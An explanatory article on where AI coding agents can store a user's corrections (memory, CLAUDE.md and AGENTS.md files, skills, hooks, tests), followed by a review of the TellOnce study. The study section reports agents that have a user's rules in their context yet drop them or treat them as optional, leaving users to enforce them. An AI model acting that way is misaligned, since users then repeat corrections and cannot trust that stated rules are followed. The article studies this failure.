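# When an AI Agent Should Turn a User's Correction into a Lasting Rule, Memory or Hook

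## What can an AI agent do with a correction?

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out tasks by calling tools, such as editing files or running commands. For example, a coding agent asked why a login page fails may read the source files, add print statements, run the program, change a few lines and report back. Other agents work similarly with email, calendars and documents. A *correction* is a message in which the user tells the agent that its behaviour was wrong or should be different.

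The agent can fix the problem and carry on. It can also save the lesson to apply in later work. Saving the lesson is harder than it sounds, partly because users rarely say how long a correction should hold and partly because an agent by default keeps nothing between conversations.

### Why a correction is normally gone by the next session

An AI agent uses a language model, which takes in text and continues it. As *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) explains, everything such a model does depends on its context window, the text it receives at each step. A user's correction becomes part of that text, but the model itself is the same after the conversation as before it.

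The *harness* is the separate software that fills the model's context window, runs the commands the model generates and blocks those it has no permission to run. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) describes it as the system around the model that controls, among other things, what text the model receives, which tools it may call and where to store anything that must outlast a single step. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) adopts the formula that an agent is a model plus a harness. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) cites Claude Code's documentation, in which Claude Code is the harness and Claude is the model inside it. The same paper rightly notes that people use the word loosely, sometimes for a whole product and sometimes for one layer of it. Here it means only the layer that supplies the model's context, runs its tools and enforces permissions.

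A *session* is one continuous run of an agent, and it starts without the conversation from earlier runs. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls the model on its own a stateless text-completion engine, meaning that it keeps nothing between uses. The guide makes the harness responsible for all memory. Anthropic also states in its Claude Code documentation that every session starts with a fresh context window.

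Suppose a user corrects an agent on Monday. The correction normally stays in the context window for the rest of that session, where the model can act on it. If the session runs long, however, the harness may replace older parts of the conversation with a summary, which might omit the correction. When the user opens a new session on Tuesday, the context window no longer contains Monday's conversation. The agent starts without the correction unless somebody saved it where the harness will load it.

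### One correction and the possible responses to it

Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *TellOnce*, present a research system that turns users' corrections into rules and checks for later tasks. One of their examples is useful enough to keep for the whole discussion:

"You left debug files again. Clean them before stopping."

The correction about debug files is paraphrased from the records of one user who had worked with coding agents daily for about two months. Debug files are the scratch scripts, logs and dumps of intermediate data left over from looking for a fault. They help during the search but clutter the project afterwards.

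The message is ambiguous. "Clean them" refers to particular files that exist now. "Before stopping" could mean before this session ends, or describe a habit the user wants the agent to have. "Again" suggests the habit. A person who had worked with this user for a month would know which the user meant, but the agent has only two short sentences to go on.

The minimal response is to acknowledge the mistake. The agent apologises, agrees that the debug files should not be there and perhaps promises to clean up next time. Sometimes the situation allows nothing more, for instance when the user remarks that a finished explanation was too long and then moves on. But an acknowledgement leaves the debug files in place. The promise makes things worse if the agent has stored nothing, because the next session will begin without it and the user now has reason to think the matter is settled.

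Fixing the present work means deleting the files. This is routine, except that the agent has to work out which files it created and which belong to the user. The fix is enough for a *one-off correction*, which the user means only for the current task. A *lasting correction* is one the user wants the agent to follow in later tasks too, so the fix meets only half of the request.

An agent that cannot tell which kind of correction it has received can ask, "I've removed the three files. Should I always do this before finishing, or only in this project?" The user needs only a moment to answer, and the reply tells the agent something the original message did not. The agent can remove the files before asking because they have to go whatever the user replies.

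An agent can save the lesson as guidance, which creates a *stored rule*, a lesson from a correction in any form that later sessions can use. The agent can put the rule in an *instruction file*, a text file such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md that it reads as guidance, or in *memory*, notes that the agent or its harness writes and later reads back. A longer procedure can become a *skill*, a package of instructions that the harness loads only when it is relevant. These options differ in important ways, but in each case the rule reaches the model as text in the context window, and the model might not act on it.

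Writing the rule also takes more interpretation than it may seem. Zhou and colleagues give this version of the example as a written rule: "Before stopping, remove temporary or debug files introduced during the task." It expands the user's "them" to a whole class of files. It also covers only files from the current task, a limit the user never stated. Most users would want that limit, because without it an agent might delete somebody else's logs. Their version for a memory system omits the limit and records only that the user prefers to have debug files cleaned up before coding tasks end. Both are reasonable readings of the same two sentences, but they would allow an agent to delete different files.

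Finally, the agent can enforce the lesson with an *automatic check*, which can be a hook, a test, a lint rule (an automatic test of how code is written) or a second model acting as judge. Each can check whether the agent followed the rule. A *hook* is a command that the harness runs at a fixed point, such as before a file edit, whatever the model decides. Anthropic says that its instruction files give the model context, and that a user who wants to block an action regardless of the model's choice needs a hook.

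Zhou and colleagues make the example checkable by restating it as a condition and a test. The rule applies when a task may create files in the workspace, the folder where the agent works. The test is to inspect that folder for temporary or debug files before the task counts as complete. A simple hook could list the new files when the agent tries to finish, and keep the session open while any of their names begin with "debug". The hook would run every time, but a check enforces only what its author specified, which may differ from what the user meant. This one would miss a scratch script named "test2", and it would keep the session open over a debugging guide that the user had asked for.

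An agent should often combine these responses. For example, it might delete the files immediately, ask where the rule should apply, save the answer in an instruction file, and add a hook later if the written rule isn't enough.

### Repairing a fault and removing its cause

Quality management, which factories and laboratories use to keep their output up to standard, has separate names for two of these steps. The 2015 edition of the vocabulary standard ISO 9000 (ISO, 2015) defines a correction as an "action to eliminate a detected nonconformity" (a nonconformity is a failure to meet a requirement). It defines a corrective action as an "action to eliminate the cause of a nonconformity and to prevent recurrence". *Quality management* (ISO, 2026) replaced that edition in May 2026 and changed some of the definitions. The nuclear agency IAEA uses nearly the same pair in its glossary and adds that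 an organisation can carry out both together.

ISO uses "correction" to mean the repair, which is something the agent does. From here on, "correction" means only the user's message, which is the sense that matters for agents, and "fix" means the repair.

The distinction between a fix and a corrective action applies well to agents. Deleting the debug files is a fix, but it leaves the cause in place, so the next session will probably produce more of them. A corrective action has to address whatever made the agent leave the files behind, and according to the IAEA glossary, a fault can have more than one cause. If the model never received an instruction to clean up, a stored rule supplies it. If the agent had the instruction from the start but lost track of it during a long task, repeating it does little, while a check at the end might help. If the project has no proper place for scratch files,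 the best remedy is to create a temporary folder that empties itself, which makes a rule for agents unnecessary.

The second of those causes is common. Zhou and colleagues describe agents that acknowledge a correction, retrieve the relevant memory or even repeat the rule in their plan, and still hand over work that breaks it. They call the difference between having a stored rule available and following it the *access–compliance gap*. Saving a lesson is therefore at best an attempt at corrective action, and its success depends on what the agent does in later sessions.

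The analogy fails at an earlier point, because in a factory the requirement normally exists before the fault does. A drawing specifies the diameter of a hole, and an inspector who measures a part that is out of tolerance knows the drawing applies to the next part too. When a user corrects an agent, it may be the first time anyone has stated the requirement, and the user seldom says how widely it applies. So the agent often cannot tell whether the user is pointing out a recurring fault or asking for a single exception. It has to infer the *scope* of the correction, which is where the resulting rule would apply: one task, some files, one project, one user or a whole team.

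The wording of some corrections makes clear how long they apply. Zhou and colleagues contrast "for this refactor only, add no dependencies" with "in this project, do not add new dependencies". (A refactor reorganises code without changing what it does, and a dependency is outside code that a program relies on.) Both instructions ask for the same behaviour, but the first applies only until the task ends, while the second applies throughout the project.

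The debug-file message falls somewhere in between. "Again" is evidence that the fault recurs, but in a fresh session the agent has no record of the earlier occasions, so it can't tell whether they happened an hour ago or over several months, in this project or in others. Without "again", there would be almost no evidence that the fault recurs. "You left debug files. Clean them before stopping" could come from someone with a firm general preference or from someone about to show the folder to a client. Even a user who generally dislikes debug files may want to keep them this week while tracking down an intermittent crash.

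### Two opposite errors

If an agent treats a lasting correction as a one-off, its user has to repeat it. Zhou and colleagues start from the premise that a user who has corrected a behaviour once should not have to do so again in every new task or session. To avoid the same problem, Anthropic advises users to write a rule down when the agent makes the same mistake a second time, or when they type a correction that they also typed last session. This advice is sensible, but it relies on the user to notice the repetition.

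The opposite error is to turn a passing remark into a permanent rule. For example, a user in a hurry tells the agent to skip the tests, and the agent records that this user does not want tests run. Similarly, a user who generally likes short answers might say "be detailed this time". Zhou and colleagues' system applies that request to the current task and leaves the stored preference alone, but it revises the preference if the user says "from now on, be more detailed". An agent that missed the difference would keep writing long answers for a user who wanted only one.

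*Over-application*, a related fault, means following a stored rule where the user did not mean it to apply. A rule that should never have been saved leads directly to this, but a good rule can too. For example, a user might ask for a log of the program's errors, and the agent might delete the log when it finishes because its rule about debug files seemed to cover it. The agent may have been right to save that rule, but it either gave the rule too wide a scope or misread it in this case.

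Saving an unwanted rule is harder to notice than failing to save a wanted one. A user who has to repeat a correction notices at once and knows the remedy. Each repetition takes little effort, though the irritation adds up. An unwanted rule shows up as odd behaviour weeks later in another task, when the user has long forgotten the remark behind it and may not know there is a rule to remove. The harm depends on the rule, so an unneeded habit of skipping tests is worse than an unneeded habit of deleting the agent's own scratch files, which is close to harmless.

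An agent that never saves corrections avoids creating unwanted rules, but it loses the corrections that users meant to last. Saving every correction keeps those but also turns one-time requests into unwanted rules. When Zhou and colleagues' system cannot reliably determine what a user wants or where it should apply, it creates no lasting rule. This results in fewer unwanted rules, but users have to repeat some corrections. An agent can also ask the user when it is unsure, though each question interrupts them.

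## Where can a correction be stored?

An agent that has decided to keep a correction must still choose where to store it. The location determines who else the correction affects, when the model receives it and whether the model can ignore it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, offers nearly all the possible locations, so most examples here come from it.

### Memory

Claude Code's *auto memory* is a set of notes that the model writes for itself as it works. Anthropic sorts them into four types:

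- *User* notes record the person's role, expertise and working preferences.
- *Feedback* notes hold the user's corrections, as well as approaches the user has confirmed.
- *Project* notes cover ongoing work, deadlines and decisions that the code and its history don't reveal.
- *Reference* notes point to information outside the project, such as an issue tracker.

The debug-file message belongs in a feedback note. The user doesn't have to ask for one, because auto memory is on by default in local sessions and the model decides whether a correction would be useful in a future conversation. It leaves out anything it could work out from the code or that is already in the CLAUDE.md files. When it saves something, the interface shows a message such as "Saved 2 memories", and the user can run `/memory` to read, edit or delete the notes.

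Each project has its own folder for these notes, with one topic file per memory and an index called MEMORY.md. At the start of a session, the harness loads the first 200 lines or 25KB of the index, whichever comes first, but not the topic files. The model opens those with its ordinary file tools when it judges that it needs them.

This makes the wording of the index important. If the line for the debug-file note reads "delete your own debug files before finishing", the model has the whole lesson from the start of every session. If it reads "feedback on tidiness", the model gets the lesson only by opening the note, which it may not do while looking for a bug because the line doesn't mention debugging. Lines beyond the cut-off don't load at all, so Claude Code checks the length of the index after each write and, if it is too long, returns an error with an instruction to shorten it.

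By default, auto memory is stored in a folder that belongs to one project on one machine, so a lesson does not carry over to the user's other projects or machines. This applies even to user notes, which often describe preferences unrelated to the project. Subagents, the helper agents that a main agent starts for part of a task, normally begin without the main agent's notes too. A subagent asked to find a bug may therefore create the debug files without having received the rule about them.

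When a user says "remember to delete debug files", Claude Code saves the request to auto memory. To put it in CLAUDE.md, where colleagues could also receive it, the user has to ask for that file specifically or edit it directly.

### Memory in other products

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, writes its memories in the background. According to OpenAI's *Memories*, Codex waits until a conversation has been idle for a while and then turns the useful parts into files under `~/.codex/memories/`. It skips short sessions, so if a user opens Codex, types the debug-file correction and leaves, Codex may never save it. If a user starts a new session immediately after a long one, Codex may not have written the memories from the long one yet. OpenAI treats memories as a helpful way to recall context and recommends putting rules that a team requires in AGENTS.md or other project documentation.

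Codex memories are off until the user enables them. At launch they were unavailable in the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom and Switzerland. *Now in Europe*, a June 2026 post on OpenAI's community forum, reproduces the changelog entry announcing their release in those places, where they are also off by default. A newer opt-in feature, Computer History, turns a user's activity in Mac apps into memories for Codex and ChatGPT. 9to5Mac reported that its initial release excluded the same places.

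GitHub Copilot handles scope more explicitly by dividing its memories into repository-level facts and user-level preferences. (A repository is a project's code and its history.) Everyone who uses Copilot Memory in a repository shares its facts, which Copilot creates only from the activity of people with write access. Preferences follow one user across repositories and don't affect other people's sessions. The debug-file lesson fits better as a preference, because Copilot's shared facts cite code, and no line of code could show that this user dislikes leftover logs.

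Copilot stored all memories at the repository level until May 2026, when GitHub added user preferences for Pro and Pro+ users (*Copilot Memory supports user preferences for Pro, Pro+ users*, 2026). Later that month, GitHub changed the permission prompt for saving a memory so that it shows whether the entry will be private or visible to all contributors (GitHub, 2026). This is a good time to show the scope, because the user still remembers what they meant.

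In early 2026, GitHub turned Copilot's memory on by default for individual subscribers, according to its announcement *Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users* (2026). On business and enterprise plans, memory is off until an administrator enables it, and it is then on for every user who doesn't opt out. The feature is still in public preview. In the code editor VS Code, memory is on by default and the agent recalls relevant entries when a session starts, according to Microsoft's *Use memory with agents in VS Code*. An experimental option there keeps repository memories in a file inside the project. The agent may include that file in a commit, a saved set of changes to the code, so one person's correction could reach colleagues.

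Microsoft also documents an older local memory, which it will remove in February 2027. One of its scopes holds plans and other notes about the current task, and lasts only for the current conversation. A one-off correction in a long session should be kept for that long.

ChatGPT has memory on by default, according to Popular Science, though its features vary by plan and region. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* describes two versions of memory. The older one keeps a list of separate saved memories, while the newer one continually updates a broader summary of the user. In *ChatGPT is getting better at remembering everything about you*, Gangwar (2026) reported that a new memory architecture that revises memories over time would go first to paying users in the United States and then to free users.

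ChatGPT's older memory list seems safer for a lasting correction than information from past chats. That information can change as ChatGPT updates what is most useful to remember, so a rule might be lost even if nobody deletes it. Temporary chats create no memories, so a correction made in one applies only to that chat, whatever the user intended.

Some coding agents handle memory much more simply. For *Harness Engineering*, Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) examined the source code of eleven harnesses. In the simplest, Mini-SWE-Agent, memory is just the growing history of the current run. They count Codex among the most elaborate for its memory across sessions, along with Google's Gemini CLI, which uses a graph to condense its context. Condensing context helps an agent get through a long task, but a correction also needs to be stored somewhere after the task ends.

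### Instruction files

People usually write instruction files, though an agent can edit one on request. In Claude Code, the file's location determines its scope. A CLAUDE.md in the project's main folder reaches the whole team through version control, which records and shares changes to the code. One in `~/.claude/`, the user's personal settings folder, covers all of that user's projects. CLAUDE.local.md is for private preferences about a single project, and an organisation can install a managed file for everyone who uses a machine. The same debug-file rule could affect one person or a whole company, depending on which of these files it is in.

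At launch, Claude Code collects the CLAUDE.md files from the current folder and every folder above it and joins them into one text, broadest first. It loads a CLAUDE.md from a subfolder when the model begins to work with files there. A more specific file does not override a broader one. If a user's personal file contains an instruction to delete debug files and the project's file contains one to keep all logs for the support team, the model receives both. Anthropic warns that the model may pick between them arbitrarily.

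Claude Code passes this text to the model as a user message, after the *system prompt*, the standing instructions at the start of the context window. The model tries to follow it, but Anthropic does not guarantee strict compliance, especially with vague or conflicting instructions. Anthropic recommends writing instructions that can be verified. Somebody could check whether the model followed "Delete the debug files you created during the task", whereas "leave the project tidy" is too vague to check.

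AGENTS.md does the same job for several competing agents. Codex includes up to 32,768 bytes of it by default, according to OpenAI's sample configuration file, *示例配置*. OpenAI says the Codex app also saves a user's custom instructions to a personal AGENTS.md.

Claude Code can also read AGENTS.md, but by default it does so only if it finds no CLAUDE.md or CLAUDE.local.md in the current folder or above. Saving a correction in a new file can therefore disable existing rules. For example, if a team keeps its rules in AGENTS.md and a member asks Claude to record the debug-file preference privately, Claude might well create a CLAUDE.local.md. Claude Code would then stop reading AGENTS.md for that user, who would lose all of the team's rules. The personal file in `~/.claude/` doesn't have this effect, and a setting makes Claude Code read both kinds of file.

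Other products store instructions in their own locations, such as `.cursor/rules/` for the coding tool Cursor and `.github/copilot-instructions.md` for Copilot. Claude Code's `/init` command reads these files when it drafts a CLAUDE.md and includes the relevant parts. A correction that a user stored for Cursor can therefore reach Claude, but somebody has to run `/init` again if the original changes.

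### Rules for particular files

A *path-scoped rule* is an instruction file that loads only when the model works with certain files. In Claude Code, it is a text file in `.claude/rules/` with a `paths` field at the top that lists file patterns, such as `src/**/*.ts` for every TypeScript file under the `src` folder. The rule loads when the model reads, writes or edits a matching file. A team can share rules in the project folder, while rules in `~/.claude/rules/` apply to all of one user's projects.

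This kind of rule suits corrections about a type of file or a part of the project. "Remove temporary print statements before you finish" could apply to `src` but not to a folder of experiments. This kind of rule suits the original debug-file message less well, because the files might appear anywhere. An agent could also create them with a shell command, which alone would not load the rule.

A small mistake can make such a rule apply much more broadly than the user wanted, with nothing on the screen to explain why. Claude Code reads only the `paths` field and ignores any other, so an agent that writes `path` by mistake creates a rule with no path limit, which loads in every session. A syntax error in the block at the top of the file has the same effect.

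### Skills

A skill suits a correction that turns out to be a procedure. In the debug-file example, the steps might be to list the files created during the task, compare them with the files the user asked for, delete the extras, restore the normal logging level and run the tests again. That is too much text to load in every session when only a few involve debugging. Claude Code loads a skill when the user invokes it or when the model selects it as relevant to the request.

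A skill can be stored in a project's `.claude/` folder or in the user's own. Skills were the most portable extension format in Barbaste and colleagues' survey, where nine of the eleven harnesses supported them as `SKILL.md` files. In some of these harnesses, agents write skills themselves.

The drawback of a skill is that the model must recognise that it applies before following it, whereas a line in CLAUDE.md is already in the context window. If a user says "fix the login page" without mentioning debugging or cleaning up, the model may never load a skill called "clean up after debugging".

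### What survives compaction

A correction that exists only in the conversation may be lost when Claude Code summarises a long session, which Anthropic calls *compaction*. A correction in the CLAUDE.md file in the project's main folder remains available because Claude Code reloads that file from disk afterwards. Claude Code reloads path-scoped rules and CLAUDE.md files in subfolders only when the model next works with files that trigger them.

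In the running example, this matters most in long debugging sessions. The user might give the correction in the first hour, the harness might compact the conversation in the third, and the agent might then finish without the instruction to clean up. So if a task is long, even a correction that applies only to that task may need a written copy. A plan or a temporary note would do, provided that the agent rereads it after compaction and removes it at the end.

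A user can also set a hook that puts chosen text back into the context after each compaction. The hook guarantees that the text arrives, but the model still has to act on it.

### Hooks

Hooks can do more than deliver text. A hook has an event that triggers it, an optional filter and usually a command to run. In Claude Code, a PreToolUse hook runs before a tool call, a PostToolUse hook runs after one, and a Stop hook runs when the model finishes responding.

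This configuration for Claude Code's settings file runs a script before any file edit:

```json
{
  "hooks": {
    "PreToolUse": [
      {
        "matcher": "Edit|Write",
        "hooks": [
          {
            "type": "command",
            "command": "python3 /path/to/scratch_only.py"
          }
        ]
      }
    ]
  }
}
```

Suppose the script permits files whose names begin with "debug" only in a folder called `scratch`. While investigating the login fault, the agent tries to create `src/debug_login.py`. Following the procedure that Anthropic sets out, the hook then works like this:

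1. Claude Code finds that the name of the tool, Write, matches the filter, so it starts the script before creating the file.
2. It sends the script a description of the proposed tool call, including the file's path.
3. The script recognises a forbidden location, writes a short reason to its error output and ends with exit code 2. An exit code is the number a program returns when it finishes.
4. Claude Code cancels the call and gives the reason to the model, which can try again in `scratch`.

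If the script returns exit code 0, the tool call goes through the normal permission process, unless the script also returns a structured answer of "deny", which blocks the call, or "ask", which sends the decision to the user. After any other exit code, the action goes ahead and the user sees an error notice. This is easy to get wrong because programs commonly return 1 when they fail, so a script that crashes before reaching its decision will usually let the edit through.

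A PostToolUse hook runs after the tool has run, so it can't prevent or undo the edit. It is useful for follow-up work, such as formatting the file the agent just changed. In the running example, it could add each new file to a list, which would help the agent tell its own debug files from the user's.

The Stop hook is closest to the user's words, "before stopping". It could search the whole project folder for debug files and, if it found any, send the model back to work with a list of them. This would catch files that the agent created through shell commands, which the filter in the example above misses. However, a Stop hook runs at the end of every response, even when the task is unfinished. If the agent pauses halfway through to ask which error message the user saw, the hook could send it back to delete files it still needs.

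A hook can use a model's judgement instead of a fixed script. A prompt hook sends the details of the event to a small Claude model, which returns a yes or no. An experimental type, the agent hook, can read files before it decides, so it could try to distinguish a forgotten log from one the user requested. Whether that judgement is worth the extra computation depends on the rule.

A hook can cover one user's projects, a single project or, through managed settings, an organisation, depending on which settings file contains it. Codex also has hooks, and Barbaste and colleagues found that it had adopted Claude Code's hook vocabulary word for word. OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* shows a PreToolUse event with a filter and a command, much as above. Codex loads a project's hooks only if the user trusts the project, which is sensible because a hook is a program that runs on the user's machine and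 a project's hooks may come from somebody else.

### Hookify

Most users who are annoyed about debug files won't write a hook script themselves, but they can ask Claude to write one or use a Claude Code plugin. Anthropic's *Hookify* describes a plugin that creates hooks from requests in ordinary language, such as a request to warn about a dangerous command. If the user runs `/hookify` alone, the plugin analyses the recent conversation and generates rules from behaviour the user has corrected.

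Each rule is a short text file with a pattern to look for. It can apply to shell commands, file edits, the user's prompts or the end of a session, and it can either warn or block. Changes take effect immediately, without a restart.

Of the options here, Hookify turns a correction into an automatic check most directly, and the user still decides when to use it. Like any check on file names, its patterns can't distinguish a leftover from a file the user wants to keep, so for this correction a warning would be a better start than a block. The plugin has 60,376 installs, which suggests that many people want a quick way to create these checks, but that number doesn't show how often the generated rules match what users meant.

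### Lint rules, tests and other project tools

A software project often has places to store a correction that have nothing to do with AI. A lint rule can reject leftover print statements. A test can fail if the project folder contains files that match a pattern, and a check on the team's server can block a merge until the test passes. These rules don't have to take up space in the context window, because the agent can learn of them by running the tool and reading the error, as a human developer would.

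These tools enforce a correction only if something runs them and a failure has consequences. An instruction to run the tests before finishing makes the agent more likely to run them, but a Stop hook runs them reliably.

They also cover different files. A check on the server examines the code the agent has committed, so it will miss a debug file that exists only on the user's disk. Adding debug files to `.gitignore`, the list of files that version control should leave out, keeps them from reaching colleagues but leaves them in the folder. A Stop hook that relies on version control to list new files might then miss them.

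Project tools normally apply to everyone who works on the code, so they suit standards the team already holds but are a poor way to record one person's taste. If one user corrected an agent for leaving in print statements and that correction became a project check, the check would reject the work of a colleague who likes to keep a few.

### The stores compared

The table gives the usual arrangement for Claude Code and for an ordinary software project.

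| Store | Who writes it | When it takes effect | Who shares it | Advises or compels | The debug-file lesson |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto memory | The agent, with or without a request | Index at session start, topic files when the model opens them | One user, in one project on one machine | Advises | A feedback note about deleting its own debug files |
| Instruction file | A person, or the agent on request | Session start, or on entering a subfolder | A user, team or organisation, depending on location | Advises | One line in CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md |
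| Path-scoped rule | A person, or the agent on request | When the model works with a matching file | A user or team | Advises | "Remove temporary print statements", for `src` only |
| Skill | A person or an agent | When the user invokes it or the model finds it relevant | A user or team | Advises | A clean-up procedure for the end of debugging |
| Hook | A person, the agent on request, or Hookify | At a fixed event | A user, team or organisation, depending on the settings file | Can compel, within what it tests | A scan for debug files at each stop |
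| Lint rule or test | Developers, or the agent on request | When a person, agent or server runs it | Everyone on the project | Compels if failure blocks the work | A test that fails while debug files remain |

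## Does a stored correction change what the agent does later?

Storing a correction usually changes what an agent does later, but less reliably than most users would expect. In the most direct test so far, agents with the user's rules in their context window passed a little over half of the checks on those rules, compared with about a third for agents without them.

### The TellOnce diagnostic

Zhou and colleagues designed the test to measure the access–compliance gap separately from other failures. They took all 32 long transcripts from the AI researcher in the debug-file example, each roughly a million tokens (words or parts of words). From these they extracted 142 records, each pairing a correction with agent behaviour that violated it.

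They turned 19 of the records into test tasks. To qualify, a preference had to appear at least twice in the transcripts, not duplicate another task's preference, and have context that fit into a single prompt. Each task gave the agent the coding request but left out the preference. One author wrote 29 checks for the tasks, and a second audited them. An agent passed a check only if its final answer or the state of its workspace complied with the preference, so promising to delete the debug files would not count.

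The other 123 records supplied the stored lessons. Every tested preference had come up more than once, so a store could contain it even though the test record was held back. Six models, which Zhou and colleagues do not name, attempted the tasks under five conditions. One condition used Mem0, a memory system that extracts facts from past conversations and searches them when a new task begins.

| What the agent received | Checks passed | Roughly how many of 29 |
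|---|---|---|
| The task alone | 31.6% | 9 |
| Up to five memories retrieved by Mem0 | 42.5% | 12 |
| The rules relevant to the task, as text | 54.0% | 16 |
| All of the user's rules, as text | 55.0% | 16 |
| The applicable rules, each with an automatic check | 70.1% | 20 |

The gap is clearest in the condition with all the rules, where the agent failed 45% of the checks even though every rule was in its context window. Retrieval could not have caused those failures. Mem0's lower score is harder to interpret because Mem0 may sometimes have failed to deliver the right memory, and the agent may sometimes have received it and not acted on it.

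Zhou and colleagues report that in the remaining failures, the agent often concentrated on the immediate coding task and dropped the user's constraint before finishing. In other cases it treated the preference as optional, completed the main request and left the user to enforce the preference afterwards. Even with the preference in context, agents satisfied fewer than half of the checks when using Mem0, and slightly more than half when given rules as text. The first version of the paper concludes that agents satisfy fewer than half, which the figures support for Mem0 but not for rules given as text.

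Cutting the list down to the relevant rules made no difference here, but the full list was only 29 short sentences, which an agent can probably handle.

The automatic checks raised compliance by another 16 points. When a check failed, the agent received a description of the violation and could try again up to three times. If the violation remained, the run ended with it on record, which is partly why compliance stayed well below 100%. The agent could not simply ignore a failed check and finish, which matters more here than how TellOnce builds the checks.

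### Why the rates may not apply to other users

Zhou and colleagues deliberately studied a single user so that different people's preferences would not conflict. The percentages therefore describe one AI researcher's habits and one set of rules. The rates might be very different for someone who mostly corrects an agent's tone, or who works with spreadsheets.

The selection of tasks matters at least as much. Every record began with a violation, and the test included only preferences that came up repeatedly. A rule that an agent followed perfectly after one correction would not have qualified. The 55% figure therefore probably understates how often agents follow stored rules in general. But the test tasks were short, and a real session of a million tokens contains far more text that could distract the agent from a rule. It's hard to know which effect is larger.

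The comparison between conditions is more trustworthy than any single rate, because all five conditions used the same tasks and models. But 29 checks is a small number, and the difference between rules as text and rules with checks is fewer than five checks per model.

### Learning from corrections and then working alone

The diagnostic gave agents stores that were already full. In their main experiments, Zhou and colleagues started agents with empty stores and tested the whole process, from receiving a correction to following it in a new task.

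In the learning phase, the agent works through a series of tasks while a second model plays the user. This simulated user has a hidden list of preferences. It reads what the agent delivers and complains if the work violates a preference, and the memory system saves what it can from the complaint. In the test phase, the agent gets new tasks and nobody corrects it. It can read its saved memories but not change them, so any improvement has to come from the earlier corrections.

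The first version of the paper, in which TellOnce was still called TRACE, used four coding agents running Claude and GPT models. It used two benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks: ClawArena, which has coding tasks with several rounds, and MemoryArena, which has tasks that depend on remembering earlier ones. The table shows how often the final result violated a preference.

| Benchmark | Test tasks | No memory | TellOnce (then TRACE) |
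|---|---|---|---|
| ClawArena | Same families as in learning | 100.0% | 37.6% |
| ClawArena | New families | 100.0% | 2.0% |
| MemoryArena | Same families as in learning | 100.0% | 60.5% |
| MemoryArena | New families | At least 99% | 97.0% |

Violations almost disappeared on new kinds of task in the coding benchmark but hardly changed on new kinds of task in the memory benchmark. Zhou and colleagues attribute the memory result to constraints that no stored rule covered. This seems right, since the new MemoryArena tasks involved formal reasoning and the earlier ones did not. A rule can only help where it applies, so an average over the two benchmarks would not mean much.

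Oddly, agents did better on unfamiliar coding tasks than on familiar ones, perhaps because the new tasks happened to involve preferences that were easier to check. Whatever the reason, the 2.0% should not be taken as the rate a user would see.

The starting point of 100% means that agents without memory never satisfied the preferences by luck. Agents do sometimes satisfy real preferences by luck, and even in the diagnostic, agents with no rules passed nearly a third of the checks. The comparison with Mem0 is more informative. Counting the original request as one turn, a simulated user on familiar ClawArena tasks needed 2.00 turns per round with no memory, 1.51 with Mem0 and 1.37 with TellOnce. So Mem0 alone removed about half of the repeated corrections, and TellOnce removed somewhat more. On unfamiliar tasks TellOnce's lead was larger, at 1.02 turns against 1.31 for Mem0.

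Another memory system, ReMe-Light, barely improved on having no memory, because its search frequently returned nothing.

Following the preferences did not make the agents worse at coding. TellOnce's ClawArena task scores stayed close to those of agents with no memory. On familiar MemoryArena tasks, TellOnce had the highest completion rate, 17.3%. But a MemoryArena task counted as complete only if the result also met the user's constraints, so the higher rate largely reflects the same fall in violations.

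### The revised experiments

Zhou and colleagues have since redesigned the experiments. They now test GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, and Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code, each with three simulated users. They compare TellOnce with Mem0, PGMem and Zoro. The most useful change is that each scenario is now used only for learning or only for testing. In the first version, the ClawArena test used later rounds of the same scenarios the agents had learned from. The new test has 474 ClawArena questions and 415 MemoryArena questions, which now cover only group travel planning.

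The researchers did not match the amount of computation across methods. TellOnce can run its checks and send the agent back to revise its work up to three times for each user message, while the memory systems get no extra attempts. Some of TellOnce's advantage may come from this chance to revise. It would be fairer to give the Mem0 agent the same number of retries, with a general instruction to review its work.

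Another problem is that the same model, GPT-6 Luna, plays the users, runs TellOnce's checks and scores the final results. If it tends to miss a certain kind of violation, it will do so in both the checks and the scoring, which would make TellOnce look better than it is. When the scorer is uncertain whether a result breaks a preference, the result counts as having no violation, so the reported violation rates could be too low for every method.

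The simulated users are decent but imperfect stand-ins for real ones, and they reproduce the timing of corrections better than the content. Zhou and colleagues compared the simulation procedure with 790 moments from the work of five real researchers. It found 95.3% of the moments when a researcher had corrected the agent, and 86.4% of its own corrections matched a real one. But only about two-thirds of its corrections expressed the preference that human annotators had identified.

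A third benchmark, SWE-Together, tests whether the lessons also help agents complete coding tasks. Its simulated user has no preferences of its own and only clarifies requirements and points out faults to get each task done. Agents learn from 60 tasks and are tested on 49 others. Zhou and colleagues report gains here too. They separately score the agent's first delivery on each test task, before it gets any feedback, because this better measures what it carried over from earlier tasks. TellOnce again makes internal repairs that the agent without memory does not, so the two agents' computation is no better matched than before.

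### Selecting rules and checking them

TellOnce picks out the rules that apply to a task, gives them to the agent as text, and then checks whether the agent complied. In an ablation, Zhou and colleagues removed the checks and gave agents the rules only as plain text. These agents still did better than agents using PGMem, so at least part of TellOnce's advantage over ordinary memory does not come from enforcement.

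The diagnostic supports the same conclusion. Giving the agent relevant rules as text raised compliance by 22 points over giving it no rules, and adding checks raised it by another 16. More than half of the total improvement therefore came from text the agent could ignore. Compliance was also more than 11 points higher with this text than with Mem0's memories.

The wording may explain some of that. Mem0's memory about debug files is phrased as a user preference, while the written rule is an instruction to remove them. An agent could treat the memory as background information. If a saved note isn't working, rewriting it as an instruction is therefore a sensible first step, and takes much less work than building a hook.

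TellOnce also seems to select rules well when there are few of them. With 47 rules in the library, it found 93.3% of those that applied to a task, so missed rules can explain only a small part of the remaining violations.

### Stored, but never retrieved

Zhou and colleagues concentrate on rules that reach the agent, but in a newer test, many rules never did. In *Why Bother Me Again?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied preferences about how an assistant should behave, such as whether it asks before acting and how much it explains. Their four simulated users are anonymised versions of characters from *The Big Bang Theory* and the American version of *The Office*. Each user goes through 99 sessions over four simulated months. The users react to what the agent does but, as in many real corrections, never name the setting they want.

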